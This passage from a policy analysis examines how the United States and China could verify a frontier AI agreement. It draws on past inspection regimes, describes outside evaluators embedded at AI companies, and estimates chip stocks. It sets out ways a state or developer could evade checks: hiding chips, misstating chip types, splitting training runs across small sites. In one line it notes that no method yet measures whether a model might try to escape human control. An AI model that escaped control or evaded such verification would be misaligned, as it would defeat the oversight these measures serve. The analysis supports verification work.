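After the agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, it drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and "complementary access", meaning entry to places outside the usual list. China's version, in force since 2002, covers information but not complementary access, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The agency's conclusions are therefore limited. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the agency found that material in the selected facilities of all five nuclear powers had stayed in peaceful use or had left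 inspection as the agreements allow. An AI agreement on these lines, with each government choosing which laboratories to list, would be easy for China to accept but would catch almost no violators.

### American inspectors and Chinese companies

The inspections described so far run through international bodies. In two other cases, China has dealt directly with American officials.

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must use auditors that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, can inspect. Chinese authorities blocked these inspections for years, citing state secrets laws among other reasons, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove companies from American stock markets if the authorities blocked inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, including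 Alibaba, faced removal, according to Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) of Reuters.

China signed an agreement on access in August 2022. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November. According to the PCAOB (2022), they chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. They deliberately picked eight audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. They read thousands of pages of unredacted working papers, interviewed everyone they asked to see and took copies away. In December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

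The board's later publications suggest that it had seen real files, although it had an interest in announcing a success. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. That November it fined the mainland and Hong Kong firms of PricewaterhouseCoopers a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Congress meanwhile shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The board continued its inspections in 2023 and 2024 and did not renew its finding of obstruction.

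Both governments could describe the agreement as a win, because the Americans decided what to inspect and the Chinese government controlled how they got access to it. The PCAOB stressed its sole discretion over what to inspect. China's securities regulator stressed that the terms applied equally to both countries, that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese authorities, and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews.

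China also reduced what the PCAOB could inspect. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, among them PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their stated reasons included cost, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits. An AI developer might likewise move its most sensitive work to an institution that an agreement does not cover.

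The other, older bilateral case is the US Commerce Department's checks on exports of sensitive goods. When the department licenses an export, its officers sometimes visit the foreign buyer to confirm that the goods arrived and are being used for the stated purpose. Under a 2004 understanding, visits in China go through the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, whose officials accompany the Americans. Beijing could therefore delay a visit without formally refusing it, and the checks largely stalled during the pandemic.

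In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, the buyer would go on a public list of unverified companies, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After 60 more days the buyer could go on the Entity List, which can cut a company off from American technology almost entirely. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the unverified list the day it announced the policy. By December it had completed enough checks to remove about 25 Chinese companies, and it removed another 27 in August 2023. The timing suggests that the threat worked, although China was also dropping its pandemic restrictions in those months.

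In an end-use check, an officer can confirm that a licensed machine is in the right building, perhaps by its serial number. For an AI chip, such a check would show who holds it but not which model it is training.

### The refusal over Wuhan

At the start of 2021, China admitted an international team to study the origins of COVID-19. Seventeen foreign experts worked with 17 Chinese experts, spent about four weeks in Wuhan and visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In their joint report, the two groups judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Some foreign members later said that China had given them summaries instead of the raw data they wanted on the first 174 known patients.

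The WHO then proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in the area of the first cases. On 22 July 2021 Zeng Yixin, deputy head of China's National Health Commission, said that China could not accept the plan. Zeng mainly objected that the plan prioritised the hypothesis that China had breached laboratory rules, which Zeng said showed "arrogance towards science". Chinese officials also argued that the first study had settled the question of a laboratory leak, that the next one should look at other countries, and that Washington was using the subject for political ends. They cited patients' privacy as the reason for withholding raw data.

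The second study never took place in the form the WHO proposed. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on origins reported that China had still not supplied the requested information on early patients, market animals and safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

Zeng objected partly because the laboratory audits implied an accusation. They would have singled out one city over an event that had killed millions of people and for which American politicians were already blaming China. Chemical inspections in China don't imply an accusation, because similar plants abroad receive the same visits. Inspections of Chinese AI laboratories that began only after an accident would meet the same resistance as the audits. Regular visits to both countries' laboratories would be easier to accept if they began before anything went wrong.

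### The laws that bind laboratory staff

Under the imagined rule on danger tests, an American inspector might ask an engineer at a company in Hangzhou for the records of a training run. Several Chinese laws would affect how the engineer could respond.

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that bear on national security and interests. It divides secrets into three grades and restricts foreign travel by people who handle them, including for a period after they leave the job. The revision also added "work secrets", a looser category for official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. These definitions are so broad that the engineer may have no reliable way to tell whether they cover the training records.

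The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. Whether an AI inspectorate would count as such a body is debatable. A company must also pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad any "important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents and data "related to national security and interests". Under the criminal law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can carry a life sentence in especially serious cases.

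The engineer would therefore be wise to refuse to answer any unapproved question, even a harmless one. An inspector could learn little from informal conversation and could not count on whistleblowers. But the laws restrict individuals and companies far more than they restrict the state, because most of the prohibitions lift once the competent authority approves. The Data Security Law directs officials to handle foreign requests under treaties China has joined or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. In the audit case, the securities regulator and the finance ministry agreed to the access and let Americans read in full the files that China had long withheld as sensitive. China also rewrote a confidentiality rule that had reserved most on-site inspection work for Chinese regulators.

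A Chinese official who cites these laws to refuse an inspection is therefore reporting a decision that Beijing could change. An AI agreement would need to name the approving authority and set a deadline for its decisions. It should also protect staff who answer inspectors' questions truthfully, since otherwise engineers would have to guess in each interview how prosecutors might later treat their answers.

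### What made the difference?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also draws on past cooperation for guidance. The Chinese cases differ in several ways that might explain their outcomes.

| Case | China's answer | Who inspects | Who chooses the sites | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Yes | International body | The inspectors, mainly from declared plants | Breach of a treaty that also governs trade in chemicals |
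| Civilian nuclear sites | Yes | International body | The agency, from China's own list | Low |
| Nuclear test sites | Yes on paper; treaty not in force | International body | The requesting state, with 30 of 51 votes | Blame for blocking the treaty |
| Audit files | No for years, then yes | American regulator | The regulator | Removal of about 200 companies from US markets |
| Exported goods | Yes, with long delays | American officials | The US government; China arranges the visit | Loss of American supplies |
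| Wuhan laboratories, second study | No | International body | The WHO, under its proposal | Mainly reputation |

Chinese officials most often ask for equal treatment and a multilateral setting. The 2025 white paper rejects attempts to replace the UN as the platform for arms control. But China has accepted inspections that lacked one or the other. It let American regulators read the audit files without a multilateral body, and since 2004 it has accepted checks on exported goods that run mostly in one direction. A multilateral body also did not guarantee acceptance, since China turned down the WHO.

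In all six cases, China agreed when it controlled what the inspectors could reach or when refusing would bring a definite loss, and it refused when neither was true. But it is easy to find a rule that fits six cases after reading them, especially a rule with two alternative conditions. The audit dispute is better evidence because the same governments argued over the same kind of files for years, and China's answer changed after Congress set a penalty. However, China's slowing economy may also have contributed to the change by making foreign capital more valuable to it at the same time.

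Threatening a penalty may also work less well for AI. Washington already withholds many of its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with, and offering to relax those controls might achieve more than another penalty. In the audit case, China could also satisfy the Americans without giving up anything vital, since its securities regulator maintained that audit papers don't normally contain state secrets. China could not plausibly say the same of a frontier model's weights or training code.

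China has accepted no foreign inspection of its own nuclear weapons. China's State Council Information Office holds that each state should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and in line with its national conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. In a 2025 submission on verifying nuclear disarmament, China said that discussing the subject builds trust, but called it "notably complex and sensitive" and proposed an expert group that would work by consensus. China's decades of receiving inspectors at chemical plants offer a precedent if Beijing comes to see frontier models in a similar way, but American negotiators will have no Chinese precedent to cite if it sees them as it sees warheads.

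## What would the United States and its AI companies open to inspection?

Russian inspectors counted warheads on missiles at American bases until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, and OPCW inspectors watched the United States destroy the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. But those were government programmes, and private companies do most frontier AI work. In treaties that cover private industry and research, the United States has kept several ways to turn inspectors away, and in 2001 it rejected one inspection system outright.

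### The right to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no general right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Congress created one for the United States in 1998, in the law that put the convention into effect. Under the U.S. Code, the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A possible threat is enough, and the clause does not require a court or the OPCW to agree.

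The same law keeps chemical samples in the country. The convention lets inspectors send samples to laboratories that the OPCW chooses, so that no government controls the analysis of evidence against itself. In the United States, inspectors have to rely on the equipment they bring or on an American laboratory. According to a summary by the Congressional Research Service (2002), the two provisions are meant to protect national security and companies' secrets. Supporters of the convention objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of its basic premises, and that the treaty would weaken if other countries copied the idea. No president has yet had to decide whether to block a challenge inspection, because no member has ever demanded one. But an American negotiator who asks China to give up any right to refuse inspections will be asking for more than the United States accepted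 for itself.

In the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, Congress also let companies sue the US government for compensation if they lose trade secrets to an OPCW inspector. A company has to give a year's notice, which the government uses to seek redress through diplomacy. If the company then makes a plausible case that an inspector took or disclosed the information without permission, the government has to disprove it. The court considers, among other things, whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. An inspector whose leak costs the government money faces at least ten years of sanctions, and a foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five.

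AI companies would probably ask for similar terms, but the terms would protect them less. A court would struggle to value stolen weights, and no payment would get them back. Similar technology appearing elsewhere would also be poor evidence of a leak, because AI laboratories often reach similar results within months of one another.

An American owner can refuse entry until the government gets a warrant, since the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The U.S. Code directs any American officials present to help the owner deal with the inspectors, so China's practice of sending officials along with American export inspectors is less unusual than it may seem to the U.S. government.

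Like China, the United States volunteers civilian nuclear sites for IAEA inspection. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, goes further than China's because it includes complementary access. However, it excludes any case in which the agency would gain access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to associated places and information. Washington alone decides when the exclusion applies.

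An exclusion worded like that could remove most of the value of an AI agreement. American companies sell frontier models to both the armed forces and the public, and the same data centre can serve both. If one classified job made the whole building a place "associated with" national security, inspectors might never get in. A narrower exclusion could cover only particular computing jobs and require the company to account for the chip time they used, though Beijing would still have to trust Washington about what those jobs were.

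### How managed access works

Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host cover or withhold what the inspectors do not need. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure for challenge inspections in detail:

1. The OPCW gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before its team lands. The state that asked for the inspection has marked a boundary around the suspect site.
2. The host may propose a different boundary, and its proposal stands if the two sides can't agree in time. Meanwhile the host, and later the inspectors, record the vehicles that leave, so that nobody can quietly drive the evidence away.
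3. The host has to admit the team within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The team then has up to 84 hours to inspect.
4. Inside, the host may remove sensitive papers, put covers over equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. It may restrict the team to a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.
5. Where the host withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there breaks the treaty. It might, for example, let one inspector look into a room that is closed to the rest.
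6. The team reports what it found and how much access it had.

Much of this would work at an AI company. Under the imagined rule, inspectors might confirm that the model on sale was the one that passed the danger tests. The company could clear its whiteboards, close the rooms where engineers design the next model, and answer agreed questions with a yes or no.

Inspectors could also choose records at random. Suppose a company lists 40 training jobs, two of which break the rule, and inspectors open ten. The chance that they miss both violations is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56 per cent. They would catch the company about 44 per cent of the time while seeing only a quarter of its jobs, provided the list was complete and the violations were visible in the records. In the earlier example of North and South, a 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating.

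At an AI company, though, logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence, which is stored on them and not in pipes and tanks as it is at a chemical plant. Inspectors would need a way to learn one fact from a file without reading the rest, and covering a screen doesn't allow that.

### The rejection of July 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol to add inspections. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random, and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft and did not believe redrafting could fix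 it.

Mahley argued that the visits would do little to catch cheats. A weapons programme can occupy a small, ordinary-looking laboratory, and a stock of bacteria can be regrown from a single vial, so inspectors can't keep accounts of it as the IAEA does with uranium. Mahley also warned that the visits would endanger secrets. American drug and biotechnology companies had a great deal to lose if a visitor identified a production strain or its best growing conditions. At biodefence laboratories, visitors might have learned which diseases the United States could not yet defend against.

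Under Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, the same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. The access Washington would tolerate may have been less than what was needed to detect a violation.

Supporters of the draft, including America's European allies, replied that the host would have controlled what visitors saw. Britain had rehearsed inspections at its own pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Supporters also thought the visits would make cheating riskier, though they did not expect them to expose every violation. Some critics added that American negotiators had pressed for weaker measures during the talks and so were partly to blame for the weakness they complained about.

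Weeks later, the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. Government agencies had built a small germ-production plant from commercially available parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and they planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials described the work as defensive and legal. But Washington would surely have been alarmed to discover the same projects in China. Regular declarations might have prevented some of the suspicion that such projects cause.

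The American objections of 2001 apply unevenly to AI. A copied model is like the vial because one small file can supply any number of users, but a frontier training run is not, because it needs a large building full of chips. The commercial objection applies fully, since American AI companies lead their field, as American biotechnology companies did in 2001, and a competitor could use what its inspectors learned.

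American chemical companies behaved differently from the drug industry. They helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, took part in trial inspections and supported ratification. AI companies could hold trial inspections too, with American officials playing the foreign inspectors. These could show, at little risk, which secrets managed access does and doesn't protect.

### What an AI company would need to protect

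An AI company's secrets differ in how much harm a leak would do and in whether an inspector has any reason to see them. The table ranks them by the harm a leak to a rival state would do, and assumes that the inspectors are enforcing the rule on danger tests.

| Secret | Harm if it reaches a rival | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high: the rival can run the model at once and train away its safeguards | To test the exact file, without keeping a copy |
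| Training methods and code | Very high: they help with every later model | Parts of the training history |
| Security arrangements | High until the company changes them: they show a thief how to reach the rest | Almost nothing |
| Customer data | High for the customers, but of limited use to a rival developer | Usually nothing |
| Unreleased plans | Moderate, and often gone within months | The names and dates of coming releases |

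The order of the first two is debatable. Stolen weights lose much of their value within months, once a newer model appears. A training method can stay useful for years, and an inspector can memorize it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names both model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states.

Customer data would matter more if inspectors were looking for undeclared jobs. Even then, they would need to know which model ran and how much chip time it used, but not what the customers' messages said. Security arrangements are harder to hide completely, because visitors walk through the doors and see the badge readers. If an agreement also required companies to guard their model weights against theft, inspectors would have to examine those arrangements closely.

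A company can therefore hide most of its customer data, security arrangements and plans without weakening the check. Hiding weights and training records would weaken it because they are the main evidence, but they are also the most damaging things to lose. Rules for visitors will not be enough to protect them, and what a hostile inspector could learn from them is a separate problem.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

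In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, offered outsiders much deeper access than any of these treaties requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

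Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic began to carry out the commitment within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the METR team's access is close to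 that of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

Two METR publications from 5 November show how these terms work in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Evaluators are more credible when they publish such disagreements.

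In the other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

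Other companies followed in part. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, responded to the essay with "Dario is right". Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

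OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Each assessor receives what OpenAI considers necessary for a particular evaluation. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

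Critics doubt that evaluators on such terms can restrain a company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the law requires banks to accept supervisors and backs that requirement with heavy fines. It also asks who will pay the evaluators, since those who earn a fraction of what their neighbours at Anthropic earn may soon apply to work there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

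A legal duty would answer the objection about revocation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes one that goes beyond the reports California and New York law already require. The duty would not by itself make the evaluators independent, and it would not resolve the scientific difficulty that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. It is much easier to determine whether a company ran an agreed test, which is the question that matters most under the imagined rule.

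### What Beijing would still need

Amodei's essay outlines three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. The third step is conditional on "the extent this is possible" and on taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The outline describes the evaluators as the key to making commitments verifiable, but does not propose that they report to a foreign government or that foreign inspectors join them. The November essay proposes coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls", which Beijing is unlikely to see as a friendly opening.

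Officials in Beijing can still learn from the arrangement that outsiders can work inside a frontier company without halting its research, so an American negotiator could not easily call such access impossible. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is also weak evidence that the evaluation is real.

But Washington would hardly accept the same evidence from China. If a Chinese AI company invited a Chinese nonprofit to work inside it, and the nonprofit published a report that the company's models were safe, with most of the best evidence blacked out, American officials would suspect that the company or the Chinese government had shaped the result. Beijing has the same reason to doubt even an honest American evaluator.

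To turn this access into verification between states, the two governments would first have to agree on a narrow question, such as whether the model on sale had passed a specified test. Beijing would also need some control over what the evaluators examine. It could name ten of the 40 training jobs in the earlier example, and the American evaluators would inspect those ten and answer the agreed question about each. Beijing would learn little beyond those ten answers, but a company that had prepared only its best records for inspection would risk being caught.

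Beijing would still be trusting American evaluators to report honestly. An expert from a country that both governments accept could read the unredacted evidence in the United States and take away only the agreed answer. Congress took a similar approach to chemical samples, which inspectors may analyse but not send abroad. Both sides could also keep a sealed copy of the evidence at the company and a digital fingerprint of it in each capital, so that either could detect later changes in a dispute. Chinese companies would have to accept the same procedure for the check to be reciprocal.

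Each additional reader would also be another target for spies. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them run public AI models at its expense, and others probed its systems in May. METR (2026) believes neither group reached sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. An expert trusted by both governments would attract more determined attackers, perhaps including the two governments' own intelligence services.

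## What could each country declare about its AI chips and data centres?

Evaluators inside an AI company can examine only the training jobs they know about. To judge whether a list of jobs is complete, a government needs to know roughly how many AI chips the rival country has, where they are and who uses them. Each government could put this information in a compute declaration. Researchers already estimate much of it from outside, but for China their margin of error is far larger than the number of chips needed for a violation.

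### What a declaration would contain

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would announce every training run above a set size in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would receive records of chip use and compare them with each country's chip inventory. Each government would therefore have to keep a standing list of its hardware and send a notice before each large run. The fields might look like this:

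| Field | What the government would state | How the other side could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Types and numbers at each site | Manufacturers' sales records, counts by visitors |
| Site | Address, and which buildings hold AI chips | Satellite images |
| Owner and users | Who owns the chips and who rents them | Company accounts, cloud contracts |
| Power | Capacity of the computing equipment in megawatts | Images of cooling equipment |
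| Transfers | Chips made, imported, exported, resold or scrapped | Other countries' customs data |
| Large training runs | Dates, chips used, total FLOP | Very little from outside |

Outsiders have already published information close to what a declaration might contain for one Chinese data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has a page called *Huawei Horinger* that places the site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. It lists Huawei as the owner of the chips, identifies them as Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and estimates the power of the computing equipment at 170 megawatts.

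The types of chip matter as much as the numbers. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing power, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). To compare chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100. Horinger's chips come to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that such conversions are approximate, because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. A declaration should therefore list the chip models and leave the conversion to the reader.

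A chip's owner may not be its user. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many large systems remotely. If the United States and China each declared only the chips on their own territory, neither would list a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia. Both would also have to declare the chips their companies own or rent abroad, and some host countries would have to cooperate.

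The two governments would also have to decide which chips to declare. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while a hidden data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart would leave ordinary computer chips out of the count, and perhaps sites with very few AI chips. But they warn that although developers put large runs in a few huge data centres when there is no limit, a developer evading a limit might spread a run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. An exemption for small sites could therefore make the rule ineffective.

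### How many chips does a hidden run need?

Suppose the agreement covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the size at which an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, made companies report a run. An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 per cent of its peak at 16-bit precision. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip does about 3.46 × 10^19 operations a day. The run therefore takes

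10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Now suppose a country has 500,000 of these chips and declares 95 per cent of them. The 25,000 it has hidden could finish the run in about 116 days.

Newer chips make hiding easier because fewer of them are needed to do the same work. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that one B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. At the same efficiency, a B200 performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

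| Chips and methods | FLOP needed | Chips needed for 100 days | Time for 25,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 116 days |
| B200 | 10^26 | 11,600 | 46 days |
| B200, with methods four times as efficient | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2,900 | 12 days |

The fourfold gain in the last row is invented, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability is clearly falling. Governments set thresholds in FLOP because they cannot set them directly in terms of dangerous abilities. If researchers find a way to reach the same abilities with a quarter of the computation, a developer can train a model the rule was meant to catch, stay under the threshold and declare nothing.

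The governments could lower the threshold every year, but it already covers runs that are small for the biggest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the efficiency assumed here, that much computing power could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. A much lower threshold would also cover university groups and small companies, and the secretariat would have to find the important notices among many harmless ones.

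### Checking the figures from outside

Each country could start with manufacturers' sales records, since a handful of companies sold almost every advanced chip in American data centres. The public records are incomplete. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI infers them from Nvidia's revenue, prices and remarks to investors. The US government could demand exact figures from Nvidia, and Beijing could demand the same from Huawei, but each side would then be relying on records the other had collected.

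Sales records are more useful when somebody also counts the chips at their destination. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

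Customs data can expose a similar gap between countries. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so its export records show where many of them went first. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of a later leg of the journey. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries record goods in transit differently, so such figures rarely match exactly, and many servers contain no AI chips. Still, a gap this large would justify questions under an agreement.

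Satellite images work best on large new sites. At Horinger, Epoch AI used seven high-resolution images to follow the construction of each building. Coloured streaks over the cooling towers showed that the fans were turning. Cars had appeared outside one building by the time Epoch AI judged it to be in use. Epoch AI left out a third zone because it lacked the cooling that AI chips need. It then estimated power and computing capacity from a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and information about the chips.

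An inspector cannot reliably estimate a site's computing capacity from its power use without also knowing the type of chip. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI needed about 1.1 kilowatts for each at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that its computing took 1.9 gigawatts in total. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, the same 170 megawatts could support about 150,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. A country that misstated a site's chip types could therefore hide almost half of the site's capacity, even if inspectors knew its power use.

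Intelligence services may learn things that images and trade records don't show, for instance from an intercepted order or an engineer who talks. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification, but they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would struggle to check its findings. They treat satellite images and public information as weaker supplements. A government that uses a secret source to accuse its rival also risks losing that source.

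These checks are more useful together, because anyone cheating would have to keep the sales records, customs entries, power use and buildings consistent with one another. The other side would still need monitoring devices inside the data centre, or access to its records, to learn what the chips are doing.

### The best current counts

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of compute acquired since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself. 何 reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

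Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The smuggling study puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 per cent of the world total, which implies about 22 million worldwide and about 16 million for the five companies. Because the 3 per cent is rounded, the companies' total could be between about 13 million and 19 million. Some of their chips are outside the United States.

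China had openly imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, judging by comparisons in the same study. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That brings the total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million from the uncertainty about smuggling alone. Figures based on verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

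Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists say were diverted from lawful supply chains, then adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. Reporters can interview these dealers because selling the chips inside China is not illegal. The most uncertain figure is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

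Other estimates overlap with this one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smuggling has probably undermined American controls significantly. Two CNAS researchers estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents available to China, including computing that Chinese users rent from Western clouds. A colleague estimated what China's AI companies would need for their work and arrived at 2.8 million. The two did not share their numbers until both had finished, though the colleague concedes that they may have made errors that happen to cancel out.

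The range for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million wide, some 45 times the 29,000 H100s needed for the hidden run. China could therefore omit enough chips for many such runs from its declaration and still agree with the outside estimates. Researchers know the American stock more precisely, relative to its size, but that stock is much larger. The 29,000 chips are about 1.5 per cent of China's estimated stock and less than 0.2 per cent of what the five American companies own, so an American declaration would have to be proportionally more accurate than a Chinese one to rule out one hidden run.

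### What China would give away

An honest Chinese declaration would list hundreds of thousands of chips sent to China in violation of American law. Serial numbers would lead investigators to the sellers and middlemen. The names of owners and sites would give Washington a list of companies to sanction as it tightens its export controls.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to curb Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers and data centres must check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place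 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The new customer records could help to check China's declaration of what its companies rent abroad, but the rule also gives Beijing a reason not to name those companies.

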